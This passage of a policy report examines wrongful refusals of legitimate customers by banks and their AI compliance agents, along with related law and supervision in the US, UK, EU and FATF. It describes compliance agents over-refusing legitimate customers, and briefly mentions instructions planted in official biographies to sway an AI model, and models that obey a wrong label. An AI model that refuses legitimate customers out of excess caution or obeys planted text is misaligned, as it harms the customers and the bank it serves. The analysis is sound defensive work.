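Both teams tested their methods only on chat requests, not on agents that use tools or assess customers, and they used far smaller models than banks now use. The methods may help less in compliance, where a wrongful refusal often results from a missing fact rather than an alarming word. A developer could try contrastive refinement on pairs of alerts that differ in one decisive detail, such as a date of birth, but neither team tested this.

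### Could criminals exploit the changes?

Any predictable way through a check may attract people the check should stop. The clearest evidence concerns limits on amounts. Launderers have long split large sums into smaller payments to stay below a threshold, a practice called structuring, which Torres and colleagues list among the usual types of alert. A bank that accepts doubtful customers with a payment limit would therefore have to apply the limit to their total payments over time and watch for linked accounts.

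For the other changes, the evidence shows weaknesses but no criminals exploiting them. The models that Jiao and colleagues tested nearly always obeyed a wrong label, so someone who could tamper with the label would control every later agent. OpenSanctions expects somebody to eventually plant instructions to an AI model in an official biography, perhaps with a statement that the person has never laundered money. Review queues may also be vulnerable. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated a queue with six analysts, and at the usual level of fraud, the rules they tested stopped 32% to 57% of the stolen money before it left the victim's bank. With five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, the rules stopped only 9% to 16%. The simulated fraudsters weren't trying to flood the queue, but real ones could, and they would profit wherever late cases go through by default.

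This objection is strong against routes that depend on what customers say about themselves, since a launderer can learn which explanation works. It is weaker against routes that depend on records customers don't control. If an agent clears people whose verified date of birth differs from the sanctions entry, a listed person would need a convincing false identity, which would probably defeat the existing checks too. The bank can also send a random sample of cleared customers to a reviewer, so that no route is completely safe for a criminal. This takes staff time, but it would help the bank estimate roughly how much crime each route lets through.

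## Which changes to law and supervision reduce wrongful refusals?

A bank has little reason to adopt better tools if refusing customers remains its cheapest option. Governments can change that by making refusal costly, making it safer to serve customers in good faith, or giving refused people a way to object. They have tried all three since 2022, but there seems to be no published evidence that banks now turn away fewer legitimate customers. In 2026 the US began to tighten some identity checks, which could increase wrongful refusals.

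### Making refusal costly

A bank that wrongly refuses someone normally loses only the income from the account, B. If it also expected to pay a penalty, R, for each wrongful refusal, its refusal threshold would rise to

(B + R) ÷ (B + R + L)

where L is its loss from serving a prohibited customer. With the earlier figures, an expected penalty of $950 raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 2%. But if the authorities discover only one wrongful refusal in 20, the penalty has to be $19,000 to have the same effect.

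The closest American measure is Executive Order 14331, which President Trump signed on 7 August 2025 and remains in force. It concerns customers whom banks turn away because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business activities. According to Nelson and Moran (2025) in *Executive Order Briefing*, the order also calls for banks to reinstate affected clients and gave federal agencies 180 days to review past practices and develop a strategy.

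The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then examined the nine largest of them. Its report of 14 October 2026 found that all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led to such refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, called this "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated against customers. But the findings are weak evidence about over-compliance, because the existence of a policy doesn't show how many people it affected. Some of the policies also restricted oil, coal and firearms companies, which a bank may avoid for reasons other than fear of breaking a rule.

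The threat of punishment is also narrow. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC issues preliminary findings on its supervisory review of large banks* (2025), the OCC said it would hold banks accountable for unlawful "debanking" and would refer cases of religious discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to the Attorney General. That Act covers credit, so it would not help a mosque that lost a current account. The order also does not help someone whom a bank refuses over a similar name or a missing document. An American charity that works in Lebanon could argue that its work is a lawful activity, but the bank could reply that it closed the account because of money-laundering risk.

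### Making good-faith service safer

The same order directed regulators to stop considering "reputation risk" when they supervise banks. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did so in a final rule of 7 April 2026, which bars them from criticising a bank or acting against it on that ground (OCC, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The rule took effect on 9 June (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). The Federal Reserve asked for comments on a similar rule in February (*Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks*, 2026) but does not seem to have finalised it by December.

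The rule removes one reason for a bank to fear its supervisor. However, it binds only the regulators and leaves the penalties for money laundering and sanctions breaches unchanged. A bank that weighs a $50 account against a $50,000 penalty would make almost the same decision as before.

The Financial Action Task Force tried to change those expectations more directly in February 2025, when it revised Recommendation 1, its basic rule on matching checks to risk. The new text requires "proportionate" measures, meaning ones that correspond to the risk and reduce it effectively. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is lower, and supervisors must take account of what a bank already does to reduce its risks, "to avoid overcompliance" (FATF, 2025). If a supervisor counts a bank's date-of-birth comparisons and payment limits in its favor, the bank has less to fear from an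 honest mistake.

FATF's guidance, which followed in June 2025, gives practical examples. In Sweden, the migration authority confirms asylum seekers' identities online so that they can open accounts, which gives banks new evidence at little cost. Dutch banks published a common standard for customers with links to high-risk countries, which makes it clearer how much checking is enough. In Singapore, people who pose higher risks, such as those who have served sentences for serious financial crimes, can get limited accounts under close monitoring, and banks must offer a review if they reject or close one.

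The guidance also advises that if two measures would both work, the "least burdensome option" is usually better, according to *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* by CGAP, a research partnership that promotes access to finance. CGAP welcomed this advice but gave a reason to doubt that allowing lighter measures is enough. International rules on money transfers allow lighter identity checks on payments below 1,000 dollars or euros, but large banks don't use this exemption for cross-border payments because countries apply it differently. A bank that sends payments to 50 countries may find one strict procedure cheaper than 50 tailored ones.

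FATF's standards take effect only when governments write them into national law and supervisors apply them. FATF revised its method for assessing countries in June 2025 to match the new text, so assessors could in principle criticise a country whose supervisors demand the same checks for everyone. But FATF still punishes countries for weak defences by putting them on its greylist, and no similar list exists for countries that shut too many people out.

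### What the UN exemption can change

UN Security Council Resolution 2664, of 9 December 2022, removes liability by permitting payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs, even if they would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze. It covers UN bodies, certain other international organisations, and aid groups that take part in UN-coordinated relief plans, along with their partners. For the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the exemption originally lasted two years, but the Council extended it indefinitely in December 2024.

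Under the threshold formula, if the exemption cut a bank's expected loss from a prohibited humanitarian payment from $50,000 to $10,000, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. But the bank would have to establish that the exemption applies. If that cost $30, the threshold would be only 0.2%, and if it cost $50 or more, the bank would refuse the payment whatever the risk.

The British charity might gain little from the exemption. Nothing forbids its payment to the clinic, so it doesn't need one, and a small charity that raises its own money may not be among the groups the resolution covers. The exemption would help it only by making the bank less worried about an unexpected link to a listed person.

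No study seems to compare the number of delayed or refused humanitarian payments before and after the resolution. The survey of American nonprofits in which 37% reported delayed transfers dates from 2017. Repeating it with the same questions and a new random sample would be a simple way to check whether banks have changed, though wars and new sanctions since 2022 would complicate the comparison.

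### American identity checks since May 2026

Executive Order 14406, which Trump signed in May 2026, asks banks to pay more attention to customers' immigration status but doesn't require them to check everyone's citizenship. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the Treasury and financial regulators had until mid-November to consider stricter rules on customer identification, including the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates. NCLC, a consumer-law group, says the order also told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to treat possible deportation as a factor in whether someone without permission to work can repay a loan. The bureau issued a statement saying so on 8 June.

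On 12 June the Treasury issued guidance that lets banks share information in real time about customers they suspect, and an advisory on signs that a customer may lack legal status. One such sign is an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which undocumented immigrants use disproportionately (Sweet, 2026, *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*). If one bank shares a warning based on a customer's ITIN, a second bank's agent may see the same ITIN and count it as further evidence, although neither bank has found anything else.

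Banks, particularly smaller ones, are also unsure what they are expected to do under the guidance, according to *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026). Calfee and Craswell showed that such uncertainty can lead to too much caution or too little, and that too much is more likely when a slight breach brings a large penalty. If banks expect such penalties, a voluntary check could become standard practice without anyone requiring it.

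On 17 November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed changes to the checks on people who own or control a business customer. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three:

- Banks would not have to identify the owners again each time the business opens another account, which makes permanent an exemption that FinCEN had already granted.
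- Banks could ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
- Banks could no longer accept an ITIN in place of a Social Security number.

These changes are still proposals, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The first should reduce wrongful refusals slightly, because it lowers the cost of serving a business. The second could increase them. It would let banks collect information that may help in "addressing supervisory concerns", according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). A bank may then ask for more than it needs if it thinks that will satisfy an examiner.

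The third change could reduce a country's count of wrongful refusals even as more people lose access. If a restaurant's part-owner had an ITIN but no number that the rule accepts, the bank would have to turn the business away. That refusal would no longer be over-compliance, because the rule would require it.

WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may question why they asked about immigration status. That possibility makes excessive checks a little riskier for banks, but it is further off than their next examination.

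### Notice and written reasons in Britain

Under regulations made on 12 June 2025, British banks must now explain why they close certain accounts and give 90 days' notice instead of two months. The reasons in the notice must be "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). Banks must also tell customers about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

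The rule covers open-ended contracts that customers entered into on or after 28 April 2026, so it does not help a charity that opened its account in 2019. It also does not help an applicant whom the bank rejects or a customer whose payment the bank holds.

The extra month may give the people the rule covers enough time to find another bank, and a specific reason may let them correct a mistake. If the bank tells the charity that its trustee's name resembled one on a sanctions list, he can send his date of birth. If the bank says it has stopped serving charities near conflict zones, he knows that more documents won't help. But the rule could also make banks more cautious about whom they accept, since a doubtful account is now harder to close.

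It is too early to know whether the rule works. The ombudsman's figures for January to March 2026, just before the rule took effect, could serve as a baseline. But a later rise in complaints would not necessarily mean more wrongful refusals, because customers who are given reasons and told they can complain are more likely to do so.

### Giving reasons without tipping off a suspect

British, American and EU law require a bank that suspects money laundering to report it to the authorities, and forbid it to tell the customer about the report. A launderer who knew of the report could move the money or destroy records. In Britain, an employee who reveals such a report in a way likely to harm an investigation can go to prison for up to two years.

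Withholding reasons only from suspects would still tip them off. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts in a month, 50 of them after a suspicious activity report. If it explains the other 950 closures, the 50 customers who receive no explanation can work out that the bank has reported them. If it also withholds reasons from 450 others, chosen at random, an unexplained closure means only a 10% chance of a report. But then 450 people who may have done nothing wrong don't know what to dispute.

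Banks can often reveal the facts behind a decision without revealing a report. Sanctions lists are public, so a bank can usually tell the trustee that his name resembles an entry. It can also tell customers which document is missing or which type of business it no longer serves. Similarly, American law bans disclosing the report or anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying transactions and documents.

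When telling a customer the facts behind a refusal would alert a suspect, an independent reviewer can read the file in the customer's place. The Financial Ombudsman Service can accept some evidence in confidence, so it can review a bank's decision without showing the customer everything. This protects investigations better than a full explanation would, but the customer may have to argue against evidence they have never seen.

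### Rights against an automated refusal in the EU

The strongest right now in force comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

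Article 22 may still apply to a bank even if an employee approves the agent's recommendations. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a compliance agent whose recommendations a reviewer nearly always accepts.

In February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand of how the firm actually used their data. A firm may be able to meet this demand by explaining how different data would have changed the result. A bank could work this out with matched cases, by changing the trustee's date of birth and running the agent again.

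These rights belong to individuals, so a charity can't invoke them when a bank closes its account, although a trustee might be able to if the decision was about him. Member states can also restrict these rights to protect criminal investigations.

The EU's AI Act adds only limited protection against wrongful refusals. Since August 2026, AI systems that deal directly with people have had to make clear that they are AI, which would cover an agent that asks a customer for documents. The Act also creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with "high-risk" systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay may not matter much for compliance agents, because the list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy but exempts the detection of financial fraud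 and doesn't mention money-laundering or sanctions checks by banks.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will fill much of this gap. From 10 July 2027, it will require "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. The customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. Because this right belongs to the customer, it should also cover charities and companies.

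### The case against forcing banks to serve

A law requiring banks to accept anyone they can't prove is prohibited could do more harm than good, because the people banks refuse are riskier than other applicants. In the earlier example of a specialist bank, about 3.1% of these people were prohibited, so if the law made a bank serve 1,000 of them, about 969 would be legitimate and 31 prohibited. If each legitimate customer brings $1,000 of value and each prohibited one causes $50,000 of harm, society would gain $969,000 and lose $1.55 million.

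Requiring the bank to check the applicants again with a new and independent method is easier to defend than requiring it to accept them. A check that catches 95% of the prohibited applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones would leave society about $880,000 better off. The bank itself would still lose about $30,000, so higher fees or a subsidy would have to cover that loss.

Banks could also evade a duty to serve by repeatedly asking for more documents until the customer gives up. Supervisors would have to punish banks both for serving the wrong people and for refusing the right ones, often on the same limited information. And a British law can't make an American correspondent bank process the charity's payment.

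On the other hand, a person can't easily live without an account, and competition helps little if every bank makes the same mistake. As a compromise, a 2014 EU directive gives consumers who live in the EU legally, including asylum seekers, the right to a basic payment account, but a bank must still refuse if opening one would break anti-money-laundering rules. The right doesn't cover charities or businesses, which have been the targets of much of the de-risking.

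### Which measures reach an agent's settings?

A bank can satisfy most of these measures by rewriting its policies while its agent keeps the same thresholds, instructions and training.

| Measure | What it could change in the agent | How a bank could comply without much change |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on supervising reputation risk | Remove bad publicity from its instructions and risk scores | Do nothing, since the rule binds only regulators |
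| FATF's call for proportionate checks | Make it try the least burdensome adequate check first | Describe the existing checks as proportionate |
| UN humanitarian exemption | Make it test for an exemption before it stops a payment | Mention the exemption in staff guidance |
| British duty to give reasons | Make it record which component caused the closure | Have a language model write a plausible letter |
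| EU right to human intervention | Send contested cases to someone with the time and power to overrule it | Have an employee approve its recommendations |
| Proposed US ban on ITINs | Make it reject the number | None, because the change has to be in the system |

A stricter measure is easier to build into software than a proportionate one. A developer can block a type of identity number with one fixed rule, and an examiner can check within minutes that it works. No single rule can make an agent proportionate, so the bank has to decide what "proportionate" means and then show that the agent follows that definition. Deleting a strict instruction may not be enough to stop wrongful refusals, because an agent that learned from analysts' past decisions can keep avoiding the customers those analysts avoided.

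Supervisors could influence the agent's settings by testing its decisions as well as reviewing the bank's documents. Each year, an examiner could give the agent a mix of legitimate and prohibited test customers, with realistic names and incomplete files. The bank would then have to change the agent's behaviour to improve its score.
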